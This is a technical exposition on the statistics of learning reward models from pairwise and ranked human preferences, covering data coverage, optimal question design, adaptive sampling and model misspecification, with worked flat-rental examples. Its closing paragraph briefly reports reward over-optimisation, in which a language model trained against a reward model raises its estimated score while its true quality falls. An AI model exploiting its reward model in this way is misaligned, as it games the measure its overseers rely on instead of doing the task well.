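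In theory, no other method has a better rate for problems like these. Consider all problems in which Σ is invertible and the best policy has length at most Λ, with v = 0. Theorem 3.10 in the paper states that for d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n at least a constant times dΛ², every method has a loss of at least order

Λ√(d/n)

on some problem in this family.

The proof uses d/3 prompts with three responses each. For each prompt, the second response is slightly better than the third, and the first is either slightly better or slightly worse than the second. Most comparisons are between the second and third responses, and only a fraction 2/Λ² are between the first and third. Each prompt therefore has about 6n/(dΛ²) comparisons that involve the first response. These are too few to reliably detect a utility gap smaller than about Λ√(d/n), so any method often picks the wrong response and loses utility equal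 to the gap.

This bound matches the upper bound in d, n and Λ, but the upper bound has an extra factor of 1/γ. The two bounds therefore don't establish how much caution is needed when some choices are nearly certain.

### Other measures of coverage

Research on reinforcement learning often measures coverage with probabilities instead of features. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) defines single-policy coverage as the largest ratio, over all prompts and responses, between a response's probability under the best policy and its probability under the model that generated the data. All-policy coverage is the largest such ratio over every policy in the class. If the best policy always gives a response that the data-generating model produces one time in a thousand, the single-policy ratio is at least 1,000.

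A 2021 result by Rashidinejad and colleagues shows that finite single-policy coverage is necessary and sufficient for learning from a fixed data set with numerical rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that if the coverage ratio is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that produced the data. A linear utility weakens the requirement, because people's choices about one response also provide information about others with similar features. The four-option example has an infinite ratio, since option 4 never appears, but its length is only 1 when v = 0.

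*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) points out that preference data, unlike numerical rewards, must cover the differences between features and not just the features themselves, because any features that both options share cancel out. One of its settings assumes uniform coverage, meaning that Σ is bounded below by a positive constant in every direction. That assumption would make pessimism less important, but it fails in the four-option example.

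Probability ratios can multiply over a sequence of actions. If the right action is twice as likely under the best policy as in the data at each of ten steps, the whole sequence is 1,024 times as likely under that policy. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves a guarantee for preference data that depends on how well the data cover the best policy's individual states and actions, rather than its entire sequences.

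Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, show how harmful poor coverage can be for language models. A base model generates both responses in every pair, and the aim is to recover a target model that favours responses with higher utility. Kim and colleagues measure coverage by the smallest C for which the covariance of the features under the target model is at most C times their covariance under the base model. C is never larger than the largest ratio of target to base probability, and can be much smaller.

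In the hardest case considered, the base model gives almost all its probability to one response, while the target spreads its probability almost evenly over d responses. Most pairs then contain the same response twice, so comparing them gives no information. Once n exceeds about Cd², no method that uses only these pairs can guarantee an expected KL divergence from the target below order C/n. If the absolute weights sum to at most B, C can be of order e^B. Sampling new pairs from the updated model avoids this limit, because each update improves the coverage of the next batch.

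### What the analyst has to know

The guarantee for pessimistic choice depends on how well the data cover the best policy, and the analyst doesn't know which policy is best. They can compute the length of every candidate relative to v, but these lengths establish a strong guarantee only if every policy that could still be the best is well covered. In the four-option example with v = 0, options 1 and 2 have length 22.4 and option 4 has length 1. The confidence set doesn't rule out any of these three as the best, so the analyst can't tell whether the guarantee is strong or useless.

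The radius f also depends on B and γ. If B is too small, θ* can lie outside the confidence set, and the guarantee fails. If B is too large, the penalty keeps the method at the reference policy. In the example, the method needs about 29,000 comparisons before it selects option 4 when B is 2, and about 1 million when B is 4. An analyst could tune f by trial and error, but the theorem doesn't cover a radius chosen that way.

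When developers train a whole network as the reward model, they generally can't compute the worst case over the confidence set. Zhu and colleagues suggest approximations, including the penalty in InstructGPT that keeps the trained model close to the original one, and argue that their analysis gives a reason for such penalties. But the InstructGPT penalty depends on how much the response probabilities change, not on which feature differences raters have compared. A response that the original model often gives can therefore receive little penalty even if its utility is almost unknown.

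## Which comparisons should be collected?

An analyst who can choose which pairs to compare can get a more accurate estimate from the same number of answers. The analyst usually starts with a pool of candidate pairs, such as all pairs of responses a language model generated for each prompt. A design gives each pair a share of the n comparisons. These shares determine Σ, so the analyst can compare designs before collecting any answers.

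### Three criteria

If every answer had the same variance, the large-sample covariance of the MLE would be proportional to Σ⁻¹/n. Statisticians use three standard measures of how small Σ⁻¹ is.

| Design | What it optimises | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A-optimal | smallest tr(Σ⁻¹) | total squared error in the weights |
| D-optimal | largest det(Σ) | volume of the confidence region for θ |
| G-optimal | smallest value of the largest xᵀΣ⁻¹x in the pool | error on the worst-covered pair |

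Li and Xu point out that A-optimality matches the lower bound of tr(Σ⁻¹)/(8n) on the squared length of the error. Its drawback is that the design depends on the units. Suppose rent is recorded in hundreds of euros, and the pool contains one question about a balcony, with x = (1, 0), and one about a rent difference of €200, with x = (0, 2). The D-optimal design asks each question equally often, while the A-optimal design gives two thirds of the comparisons to the balcony. If the analyst records rent in euros instead, the rent question becomes x = (0, 200). The D-optimal design stays the same, but the A-optimal share for the balcony rises to 99.5%, because errors in the weight per euro are numerically much smaller.

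Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that D-optimal and G-optimal designs are the same if the shares can be any fractions. Under such a design, the largest xᵀΣ⁻¹x in the pool is exactly d. It can't be lower, because the average of xᵀΣ⁻¹x over the questions asked is always d. The derivative of log det(Σ) with respect to a pair's share is also xᵀΣ⁻¹x, so if any pair were above the average, moving some share to it would raise the determinant. No pair is therefore above the average in a D-optimal design. Conversely, a design in which no pair is above d is D-optimal, because log det(Σ) is concave in the shares.

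By the transfer rule, a D-optimal design limits the error in the log-odds of every pair in the pool to √d times the Σ-seminorm of the parameter error. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to questions in which people rank a list of options. It also shows that some optimal design uses at most d(d+1)/2 different questions, however large the pool is.

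### Balancing a questionnaire

Li and Xu give an example with two possible questions, whose feature differences are (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). The table compares splitting 100 comparisons evenly between them with using the first question once and the second 99 times.

| | 50 and 50 | 1 and 99 |
|---|---|---|
| tr(Σ⁻¹) | 2 | 50.5 |
| det(Σ) | 1 | 0.04 |
| Largest xᵀΣ⁻¹x | 2 | 100 |
| Coherence level μ | 1 | 50 |

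With n comparisons, the uneven design has μ = n/2. All three criteria favour the even split.

With a larger pool, the optimal shares are rarely whole numbers of comparisons. Rounding them up adds at most d(d+1)/2 questions, as Mukherjee and colleagues note. That is 55 questions for ten weights but 8.4 million for 4,096. Li and Xu use an exchange algorithm instead, which works with whole numbers:

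1. Find the optimal fractional shares and round them to a questionnaire of N questions.
2. Look for a question in the questionnaire and a candidate in the pool whose exchange would raise det(Σ), and swap them.
3. Stop when no swap helps.

The result may not be the best possible questionnaire, but its coherence level is always below 2. Let M be the sum of xxᵀ over the N questions. Replacing question y with candidate x multiplies det(M) by

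(1 + xᵀM⁻¹x)(1 − yᵀM⁻¹y) + (xᵀM⁻¹y)².

When the algorithm stops, this is at most 1 for every y. Adding up the N inequalities, and using the fact that the values of yᵀM⁻¹y sum to d, gives

xᵀM⁻¹x ≤ d/(N − d + 1), and therefore μ ≤ N/(N − d + 1).

The coherence level μ also can't exceed N/d in any questionnaire. The smaller of these two limits is at most 2 − 1/d, and it is about 1.1 when there are ten questions per weight. Li and Xu collect more answers by repeating the whole questionnaire, which leaves μ unchanged.

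A low μ removes one obstacle to a finite MLE and to accurate predictions for the worst compared pair. But μ is a relative measure, so it can be low even when the pool contains little information about some direction. If no two flats in the pool differ by more than five minutes of commute, the commute weight will be imprecise under every design, and the analyst needs different flats to estimate it well.

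### Large differences or close choices?

All three criteria reward large feature differences, because larger differences increase Σ. But a large difference can also make the answer predictable, which lowers the answer's variance, and the Fisher information is xxᵀ multiplied by that variance. The next table shows this trade-off for two flats that differ only in rent and a person whose rent weight is −0.4 per €100.

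| Rent difference | Chance of choosing the cheaper flat | Information per answer |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 60% | 0.24 |
| €300 | 77% | 1.60 |
| €600 | 92% | 2.75 |
| €1,200 | 99.2% | 1.17 |
| €2,500 | 99.995% | 0.03 |

A design based on Σ alone would pick the €2,500 question, which is almost useless. For a single weight, the information is greatest when the log-odds are about 2.4. For this person that means a difference of €600, but for someone with twice the weight it means €300. The best question therefore depends on the weight the analyst is trying to estimate.

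With several weights, two options can differ greatly and still be a close choice. If the person's commute weight is −0.6 per ten minutes, a flat that is €300 cheaper and 20 minutes further away is exactly as good as its rival. The answer then has the maximum variance of 1/4, and x is still large. But an analyst also needs some questions where one option is clearly better, because if θ*ᵀx is zero for every pair, then ‖θ*‖_Σ is zero and the answers can't determine the length of θ*.

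One way to handle the unknown θ* is to use the lower limit γ on the variance. The Fisher information is at least γΣ, so a design that maximises det(Σ) also maximises a lower bound on the determinant of the information. Mukherjee and colleagues take this approach, assuming that θ and every feature vector have length at most 1, so log-odds lie between −2 and 2 and variances between 0.105 and 0.25. Treating the variances as equal can then misstate the relative value of two comparisons by a factor of at most 2.4. If log-odds could reach 10, the factor would be about 5,500.

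### Designs fixed in advance

*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to reward models. The method computes the shares with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly moves some share to the pair that is currently worst covered. Raters then answer all the questions in one batch, which is how developers usually work with them.

The theory bounds the utility lost, on the worst prompt, by picking the response with the highest estimated utility. This loss is at most the error in the estimated log-odds of one pair. The design limits the Σ⁻¹-norm of every pair's feature difference to about √d, and the Σ-seminorm of the estimation error is of order √(d/n), so the loss is at most of order d/√n. Scheid and colleagues prove this upper bound up to a logarithmic factor, and a lower bound of order d/√n for every method.

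The constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart. With 16 weights and 95% confidence, their upper bound falls below 2, the largest loss that their assumptions allow, only at about 760,000 comparisons. At that sample size the lower bound is about 0.00003. Much of the gap comes from the proof of the upper bound. Because the questions don't depend on the answers, the halved explicit bound applies to the constrained MLE. With the optimal shares, that bound falls below 2 at about 3,250 comparisons.

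The analyst also has to know the pool in advance. Scheid and colleagues show that if prompts arrive one at a time in an order chosen by an adversary, no method can guarantee that the loss tends to zero.

### Choosing the next question

A simpler method is to choose the questions one at a time. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking next about the pair whose feature difference x has the largest value of xᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹x, which is the pair that the data cover worst. Adding a question multiplies det(M) by 1 + xᵀM⁻¹x, so the same choice also raises the determinant most.

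The rule never uses the answers to choose questions. If the pool is fixed, an analyst could therefore work out the whole sequence of questions beforehand, and the earlier error bound would still apply.

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method, APO, that uses the answers collected so far to choose the next comparison. APO replaces Σ with the Hessian at the current estimate of θ, which weights each past question by the estimated variance of its answer. A direction therefore still counts as poorly covered if all the answers in that direction were predictable. After each answer, APO refits θ and picks the next prompt and pair of responses.

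Das and colleagues give an example where choosing prompts at random fails. Each of N prompts has two responses. The feature difference, better minus worse, is (1, 0) for N − 1 prompts and (−1/2, √3/2) for the last. The better response's utility is higher by log(N − 1) on every prompt. With 10,000 prompts and 100 random questions, there is at least a 98% chance that the sample misses the last prompt and every answer favours the better response. The constrained MLE then points along (1, 0) and picks the wrong response to the last prompt, losing 9.2 in utility. A D-optimal design would put half its questions on that prompt.

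Random sampling fails in this example only if loss is measured on the worst prompt. The average loss over all 10,000 prompts is less than 0.001, so the example is not a reason to avoid random sampling when the goal is good average performance.

### Why adaptive questions need a different bound

If an analyst asks about balconies until the answers favour them unusually strongly, and then asks only about rent, any chance error in the balcony estimate remains because no later answers correct it. For a person who is indifferent to balconies, the count after 100 answers has about a 5% chance of being more than two standard deviations from an even split. If the analyst can stop after 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 answers, the chance of ending on such a count is above 10%.

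The proof for fixed questions fails at the same point, because the noise V is then projected onto a space that depends on V and can align with it.

But each question still comes before its own answer. Given everything that has happened so far, xᵢ is known and the noise Vᵢ has mean zero. The running sum S = x₁V₁ + … + xₙVₙ is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value is its current value. For any fixed vector u, the expectation of

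exp(uᵀS − uᵀ(x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ)u/8)

is at most 1, because each Vᵢ lies in an interval of length 1. Averaging this over normally distributed u leads to a self-normalised bound, which Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori, Dávid Pál and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2011. Let M now be λI plus the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every sample size simultaneously,

SᵀM⁻¹S ≤ ¼ [log(det(M)/λᵈ) + 2 log(1/δ)].

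The name refers to M, which is used to scale S and is computed from the same data. If no feature difference is longer than X, the first logarithm is at most d log(1 + nX²/(dλ)). The earlier bound had d + 2√(dt) instead, where t = log(1/δ). For 50 weights, 10,000 comparisons, X = λ = 1 and 95% confidence, the square root of the noise term is about 1.8 times as large as in the earlier bound. The only other change to the proof is an extra term for λ.

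Das and colleagues prove an error bound of this type for APO. In the norm defined by the estimated Hessian, the error is at most of order

B^(3/2) √((d log(Bn/d) + log(n/δ))/n).

As in the variance-weighted confidence sets for logistic bandits, 1/γ doesn't appear.

A second advantage of fixed questions is an error bound without the factor of √d that the transfer rule would introduce. For one pair named in advance, a theorem by Jun and colleagues limits the error in log-odds to about 2.4 times the pair's large-sample standard error, times the square root of a logarithm. The theorem applies only once every question is well covered, which takes about 60,000 comparisons with ten weights, a balanced design and even choices throughout.

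An analyst can combine the two approaches by working in rounds, using the answers from each round to choose the questions for the next. The final fit uses only the last round, whose questions were all fixed before its answers came in. The drawback is that the earlier answers don't contribute to the final estimate.

### Questions that settle an ordering

Sometimes the aim is only to find out which option in each pair is better. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that G- and D-optimal designs then ask many of the wrong questions. A pair whose log-odds are between 1 and 5 has a wide confidence interval, but there is no doubt about the better option. A pair between −0.2 and 0.4 has a narrow interval and is still undecided. Their design minimises the largest value in the pool of

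√(xᵀI(θ*)⁻¹x) / |θ*ᵀx|,

which is the standard error of a pair's log-odds, up to a factor of √n, relative to their distance from zero.

Suppose two questions each involve one feature, with true log-odds of 1 and 0.2. A G-optimal design splits the comparisons equally between them. Zhao and Jun's criterion assigns about 95% of the comparisons to the question with log-odds of 0.2, which reduces the total needed to settle both orderings by nearly half.

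The criterion treats every wrong ordering as equally bad, so most of the comparisons go to pairs where a mistake loses little utility. The number of comparisons needed grows without limit as a pair approaches an exact tie, and Zhao and Jun assume no exact ties. G-optimality is a better target for an analyst who wants to avoid large losses.

The criterion also depends on θ*, so an algorithm has to approximate it as answers arrive. Zhao and Jun propose two versions, one with a guarantee that adapts to the problem's difficulty and a simpler greedy one. They report that both need fewer labels than earlier methods on real and synthetic preference data, judged by the accuracy of the reward model and the quality of the best-scoring response among several.

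### Experiments on reward data

Mukherjee and colleagues report the most detailed numbers. They compared their D-optimal method, Dope, with four alternatives: choosing lists at random, a D-optimal design based on each list's average features, a design based on clusters of similar lists, and APO. The design based on averages is a weak baseline, since answers depend on feature differences. They measured the number of wrongly ordered pairs per list, averaged over 100 runs.

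| Data | Lists | Options per list | Weights | Answers used by the closest alternatives | Answers Dope needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 400 | 4 | 36 | 100 | 60 |
| Nectar | 2,000 | 5 | 100 | 500 | 150 |
| Anthropic | 2,000 | 2 | 36 | 1,000 | 300 |

Nectar and Anthropic are public datasets of questions with several answers each. On the Anthropic dataset, where every question is a pairwise comparison, Dope needed less than a third as many answers as random selection.

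These results favour good design, but they were obtained under ideal conditions. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a utility vector to the real rankings and then simulated new answers from it, so the model was correct by construction. They also compressed each text from 768 numbers to between six and ten before building the features, which left far fewer weights than in the last layer of a typical reward model.

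The results don't show a clear benefit from adapting the questions to earlier answers. Dope fixes its questions in advance and still beat APO on all three data sets. Mukherjee and colleagues separately found no gain from a more adaptive version of their own design for pairs. Das and colleagues found that a batch version of APO clearly outperformed random sampling. With GPT-2 on film reviews, it improved both the reward model and the trained language model. With Gemma-2B on Anthropic's data, it improved the trained model. In the simulations by Mukherjee and colleagues on Anthropic's data, APO and random choice performed about equally well. The two teams used different features and measures, so their results don't settle which method is better for a full-size reward model.

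### Pairs or rankings?

An analyst can also ask for a ranking of K options instead of a single comparison. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as K − 1 successive choices. The person picks a favorite from all K options, then from those that remain, and so on, choosing each option with probability proportional to e raised to its utility. The full likelihood is the product of these probabilities, whereas InstructGPT's method splits the ranking into pairs.

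For n rankings, Zhu and colleagues prove that the error of the full-likelihood estimate is at most

C √(K⁴(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²), with γ = e^(−4LB).

With nine options, LB = 1 and λ close to zero, this is about 460 times the bound for splitting, if the unspecified constants are equal.

In large samples the order reverses. The full-likelihood estimate has covariance I(θ*)⁻¹/n, which is the Cramér-Rao bound. Splitting has covariance

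A⁻¹GA⁻¹/n,

where A is the expected Hessian of the pairwise loss for one ranking and G is the covariance of its gradient. For independent comparisons A and G are equal, and the formula reduces to A⁻¹/n. The pairs within one ranking are correlated, so G is larger than A.

If all the options are equally good, both covariances have simple formulas. The following table, calculated from these formulas, shows how many independent comparisons between random pairs from the same list give as much information as one ranking.

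| | K = 4 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the ranking | 6 | 36 |
| Value with the full likelihood | 3.8 comparisons | 12.3 comparisons |
| Value with splitting | 3.6 comparisons | 10.8 comparisons |

Splitting therefore requires about 6% more rankings than the full likelihood with four options and 14% more with nine. In this case, the increase never exceeds a third, however long the rankings are. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, the full likelihood's advantage was likewise larger with nine options than with four.

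Splitting rankings into pairs causes a modest loss of accuracy, but the reported standard errors can be much too small because standard software treats the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine as 36 independent answers. In the equal-quality case, the true standard errors are √((K + 1)/3) times the reported ones, which is 1.3 times for four options and 1.8 times for nine. An analyst who splits rankings should compute standard errors from A⁻¹GA⁻¹.

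Long rankings can still save raters time, because ranking nine responses means reading nine texts, while 12 separate comparisons can mean reading 24. The calculation assumes that people rank nine options as carefully as they compare two. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to ask for preferences over at most seven options, because people can hold only a few in mind at once.

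## What happens when the answers or the features do not fit the model?

The people who answer a survey may disagree, and their utilities may depend on things the feature map leaves out. In these cases, the maximum likelihood estimate still converges to a particular utility vector as the number of answers grows, but this vector may not describe anyone's tastes.

### Where the estimate converges

Let qᵢ be the true probability that people choose the first option in comparison i, whatever process produces their answers. The expected loss is then

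E[ℓ(θ)] = (1/n) Σᵢ [ H(qᵢ) + KL(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ(θ)) ].

The entropy H(qᵢ) doesn't depend on θ. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between an answer with probability qᵢ and one with the predicted probability pᵢ(θ). As answers accumulate on a fixed mix of questions, the MLE converges to θ°, the θ with the smallest average divergence. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves this decomposition into entropy and divergence for any distribution of winners and losers.

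Each pair counts in proportion to how often people compare it. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, θ* makes every divergence zero, so these proportions don't affect the limit. If the model is wrong, θ° is a compromise between the pairs that depends on how often the questionnaire includes each one.

The feature totals still match at θ°, with the true probabilities in place of the answers:

Σᵢ qᵢxᵢ = Σᵢ pᵢ(θ°)xᵢ.

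### Two groups who disagree

Suppose 40% of flat-hunters like high floors, with a weight of 2 per floor, and the other 60% mildly dislike them, with a weight of −0.5. Each person follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the average weight is 0.5. The analyst doesn't know who belongs to which group and fits a single weight. Even with unlimited data, the fitted weight depends on which flats people are asked to compare.

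| Questions | Share choosing the higher flat | Fitted weight per floor |
|---|---|---|
| One floor apart | 57.9% | 0.32 |
| Five floors apart | 44.5% | −0.04 |
| Half of each | 57.9% and 44.5% | −0.03 |

The sign of the fitted weight changes because each answer counts once, however strong the preference behind it. When the flats are five floors apart, nearly everyone in the first group picks the higher one, and people in the second group pick the lower one 92% of the time. The sign then depends mostly on which group is larger, and the second group is. When the differences are very small, the logistic curve is almost straight, and the fitted weight approaches the average weight of 0.5.

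No other utility function would fit these answers either. People prefer the higher of two neighbouring floors 58% of the time, so utility would have to rise with every floor. But they also prefer the ground floor to the fifth floor 55% of the time.

A ranking model has a similar problem. If people compare every pair equally often, the model matches each flat's expected number of wins, so it ranks the flats by their average probability of winning, known as the Borda count. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with proving that Bradley-Terry training ranks options by Borda count rather than expected utility when preferences depend on something the learner can't observe.

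The Borda count depends on which other options are available. If the only flats are on the ground and fifth floors, the ground-floor flat ranks first. With one flat on each floor from the ground to the fifth, the fifth-floor flat wins 51.2% of its comparisons on average and the ground-floor flat 48.8%, so their order reverses.

An analyst who knows some of the respondents' characteristics can reduce the problem by letting the weights vary with them, as the flight survey did with age. Differences in taste are worse than differences in reliability. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) studies raters who share one reward but differ in how reliably they follow it. These differences can distort the fitted weights, but if every rater is more likely than not to choose the better response on any question, so is the group as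 a whole.

### An error bound around the wrong centre

The seminorm bound survives misspecification, with θ° in place of θ*. To see why, split the gap between an answer and its predicted probability into two parts:

yᵢ − pᵢ(θ°) = (yᵢ − qᵢ) + (qᵢ − pᵢ(θ°)).

The first part is noise with mean zero, as in the original proof. The second part is the misfit, which adds nothing to the gradient because the sum of (qᵢ − pᵢ(θ°))xᵢ is zero. So if the answers are independent, the questions are fixed, and θ° has length at most B, then the explicit bound holds for θ̂ − θ° with the same constants.

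But this only limits the distance to θ°. In the half-and-half questionnaire, the predictions at θ° miss the true log-odds by 0.35 for flats one floor apart and by 0.07 for flats five floors apart. The root-mean-square error is 0.25, and more answers can't reduce it. With 5,000 answers from different people, a typical 95% interval for the weight runs from −0.045 to −0.014, so the analyst would be confident that the weight is negative, although the average weight is 0.5.

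### Correcting the standard errors

The usual standard errors, from A⁻¹/n, can be wrong when the model is. The remedy is the same formula as for rankings split into pairs, known as the sandwich formula:

A⁻¹GA⁻¹/n.

As before, A is the expected Hessian and G reflects the covariance of the gradient. For independent comparisons, the analyst can estimate G by averaging (yᵢ − pᵢ)²xᵢxᵢᵀ at the fitted weights. Halbert White published the general theory for misspecified likelihoods in 1982.

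In the half-and-half questionnaire, the correction changes the standard error by less than 1% if each person answers only one question, but by much more if each answers several. Suppose 50 people each answer 20 questions about flats one floor apart. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.064, but the true figure is about 0.153, because a person's 20 answers all reflect the same taste. The analyst can account for this by adding up each person's contributions to the gradient before estimating G. The 95% interval then widens from about ±0.13 to ±0.30.

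This version needs many people, since 1,000 answers from five people would give a very poor estimate of G. Neither version changes the estimated weight at the centre of the interval, so the weight can be misleading even when its standard error is correct.

### A good fit to the wrong quantity

The Bradley-Terry model can also fit perfectly without measuring what anyone prefers. Developers sometimes build preference data from two sources, for example by labelling a strong model's response as the winner and a weak model's response as the loser. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the two responses are independent given the prompt, the data follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the score of a response is

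log [ p₊(response) / p₋(response) ].

Here p₊ and p₋ are its probabilities under the "winning" and "losing" sources.

Suppose the strong model starts 30% of its responses with a greeting, the weak model does so 10% of the time, and the responses are otherwise identical. A greeting then raises the score by log(0.3/0.1) − log(0.7/0.9) ≈ 1.35, whether or not anyone likes greetings. Comparing predicted and observed wins wouldn't reveal the problem, because the predictions are correct, so the analyst has to check how the data were produced.

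### Dropping the logistic curve

The model also assumes a particular curve linking utility differences to choice probabilities. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the curve unspecified, except that swapping the two options must swap their probabilities.

Their method needs one continuous feature whose effect has a known sign and whose differences are large enough to outweigh everything else. For flats this could be rent, counted negatively. Fixing its weight at 1 sets the scale of utility. Let z be the difference in this feature, u the rest of the utility difference and F the unknown curve. If the noise is symmetric with mean zero, then

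∫ [F(u + z) − 1(z > 0)] dz = u,

where 1(z > 0) is 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The shape of F has dropped out. In practice, the analyst subtracts 1(z > 0) from each answer, divides by an estimate of the density of z and fits the remaining weights by least squares.

Song and colleagues compared this with maximum likelihood in 1,000 simulations, with about 100 items and one comparison per pair. The table gives the average error in the score of one item, whose true score is 0.46.

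| Noise | Maximum likelihood | Semiparametric method |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.167 | −0.008 |
| Logistic, standard deviation 1 | 0.206 | −0.016 |
| Mixture of two normals, standard deviation 1 | 0.216 | 0.006 |
| Standard logistic | 0.012 | −0.070 |

Maximum likelihood does better when its assumptions hold, as the last row shows. The other rows make it look more fragile than it is. In the second row the noise is still logistic, but its standard deviation is 1 instead of the standard 1.81. The fitted model fixes the weight of the special feature at 1, so it can't adjust to the new scale. Estimating that weight too would recover the right ratios between weights. The errors in the first and third rows are similar in size to those in the second, so most of them probably come from the same mismatch in scale rather than from the shape of the curve.

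In the same simulations, maximum likelihood estimated the weights of two other features with almost no bias under all four kinds of noise. The design of the simulations may explain this. The special feature is 0.5 times the first of these features minus 0.5 times the second, plus noise, and their true weights are −0.5 and 0.5. The effects of these two features on the choice therefore cancel exactly, and the misfit is unrelated to either feature. Other designs could give a different result. Song and colleagues suggest that the large number of comparisons may explain the low bias, but more data don't remove a bias due to misspecification.

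### Weaker assumptions need more pairs

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a connected comparison graph is enough to determine every option's score. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows that this is no longer true under a weaker assumption called strong stochastic transitivity. That assumption requires only that the options have a true order, and that an option's chance of winning never falls when its opponent is replaced by a lower-ranked one.

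Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and beats C 70% of the time, and nobody has compared B with C. The Bradley-Terry model gives B and C equal scores and predicts that B would beat C half the time. Under the weaker assumption, B could beat C anywhere from 30% to 70% of the time, and further comparisons with A can't narrow that range.

If people compare one option with each of 99 others and make no other comparisons, the theorem by Pananjady and colleagues implies that every estimator has a worst-case mean squared error of at least 0.24 in the choice probabilities. That is barely better than predicting 50% for every pair, which has an error of at most 0.25. The bound applies when the comparison graph is fixed and the options can be arranged on it in the least helpful way. Assigning options to positions at random makes accurate estimation possible again on many common graphs.

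So predictions for pairs that nobody has compared depend heavily on the model. Even the weaker assumption does not hold for the two groups of flat-hunters, because their combined preferences have no consistent order.

### Utilities that are not linear

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) considers the case where a single linear utility is within ε of the true utility for every option. Its theorem adds 2ε to the bound on the utility lost by the trained policy, and more data don't reduce this term. An analyst who chooses the option with the highest linear utility can lose at most the same 2ε, because the linear utility may overrate the chosen option by ε and underrate the best one by ε.

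However, maximum likelihood converges to θ°, which can be a much worse approximation. Suppose three flats have no balcony, a balcony of 1 m² and a balcony of 10 m², with true utilities 0.1, 0 and 1, so a tiny balcony is slightly worse than none. If area is measured in units of 10 m², a weight of 1 gives utilities 0, 0.1 and 1, so ε is 0.1. But if people compare only the first two flats, the log-odds in favour of the tiny balcony are −0.1 and the fitted weight converges to −1. The analyst then chooses the flat without a balcony over the one with the large balcony and loses 0.9, which is more than 2ε = 0.2.

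In the earlier proof, the extra loss arises because the log-odds of a compared pair can differ from the linear prediction by 2ε, which shifts the pair's probability by at most ε/2. In the halved bound, this adds at most ε/(2γ) to the seminorm error, which the transfer rule then multiplies by the length of the new pair. In the balcony example, ε/(2γ) is about 0.2 and a difference of 10 m² has length 10, so the rule allows an error of about 2, which is the actual error in the weight. Poor coverage therefore magnifies misfit in the same way it magnifies noise.

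Pukdee and colleagues find the same pattern for general classes of utility functions, including neural networks. If the class doesn't contain the true utility, their error bound includes two misfit terms that don't shrink with n, one of which is divided by a measure of coverage. For linear utilities, this measure is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. In their simulations with two-layer networks and 16 items, poor coverage reliably predicted low accuracy, but good coverage didn't guarantee high accuracy.

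Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model, can in theory avoid the constant of 2ε. According to *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, its error can tend to zero if the penalty for departing from the original model shrinks like 1/√n and the class of language models contains a suitable optimum. DPO therefore requires an assumption about the policy instead of one about the reward.

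A nonlinear utility can also cause problems when the model is correct. Theorem A.2 by Zhu and colleagues extends their error bound to rewards with bounded derivatives:

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + (λ + α₂/γ + α₁α₂B)B²).

Here α₁ bounds the first derivatives of the reward with respect to θ, and α₂ bounds the second derivatives. Σ now averages over differences in the reward's gradient instead of differences in features. A linear reward has α₂ = 0, which gives the original lemma. Otherwise, the terms with α₂ do not vanish as n grows. With B = α₁ = 1, γ = 0.105 and α₂ = 0.01, the bound never falls below 0.32C.

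This constant comes from the proof, whereas the misfit in the balcony example is a property of the data. Zhu and colleagues show that θ* still minimises the expected loss when the reward is nonlinear, but they leave finding a bound that tends to zero as an open problem. The later result by Chen and colleagues gives such a bound for small B. For neural networks, though, θ is a questionable target, because swapping two hidden units changes θ without changing any reward, so no amount of data can determine which version is true.

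### Features learned from the same answers

When developers train the whole network on the preference data, the feature differences depend on the answers, so the proof of the seminorm bound fails for the same reason it does with adaptive questions.

In an extreme case, a network memorises the data and produces a single feature that equals 1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one. The last layer has one weight, so d/n is only 1/n, and Σ shows perfect coverage. The network may still do no better than chance on new responses.

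An analyst can avoid this by training the network on half the data, freezing it, and fitting the last layer to the other half. The features then don't depend on the answers used to fit the last layer, so the bound holds around the θ° for those features. But splitting leaves fewer answers for the last layer, and anything the features miss remains as misfit.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes how to build confidence intervals for differences in reward once the problem is a regression on feature differences. When a network is trained on the same answers, intervals based only on its last layer leave out the uncertainty in the features.

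### Over-optimisation

Errors in a reward model become more damaging when developers train a language model to maximise the reward model's score. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton reported that the true reward rises and then falls during this training, while the estimated reward keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation and usually measure it by using a larger "gold" reward model in place of human preferences.

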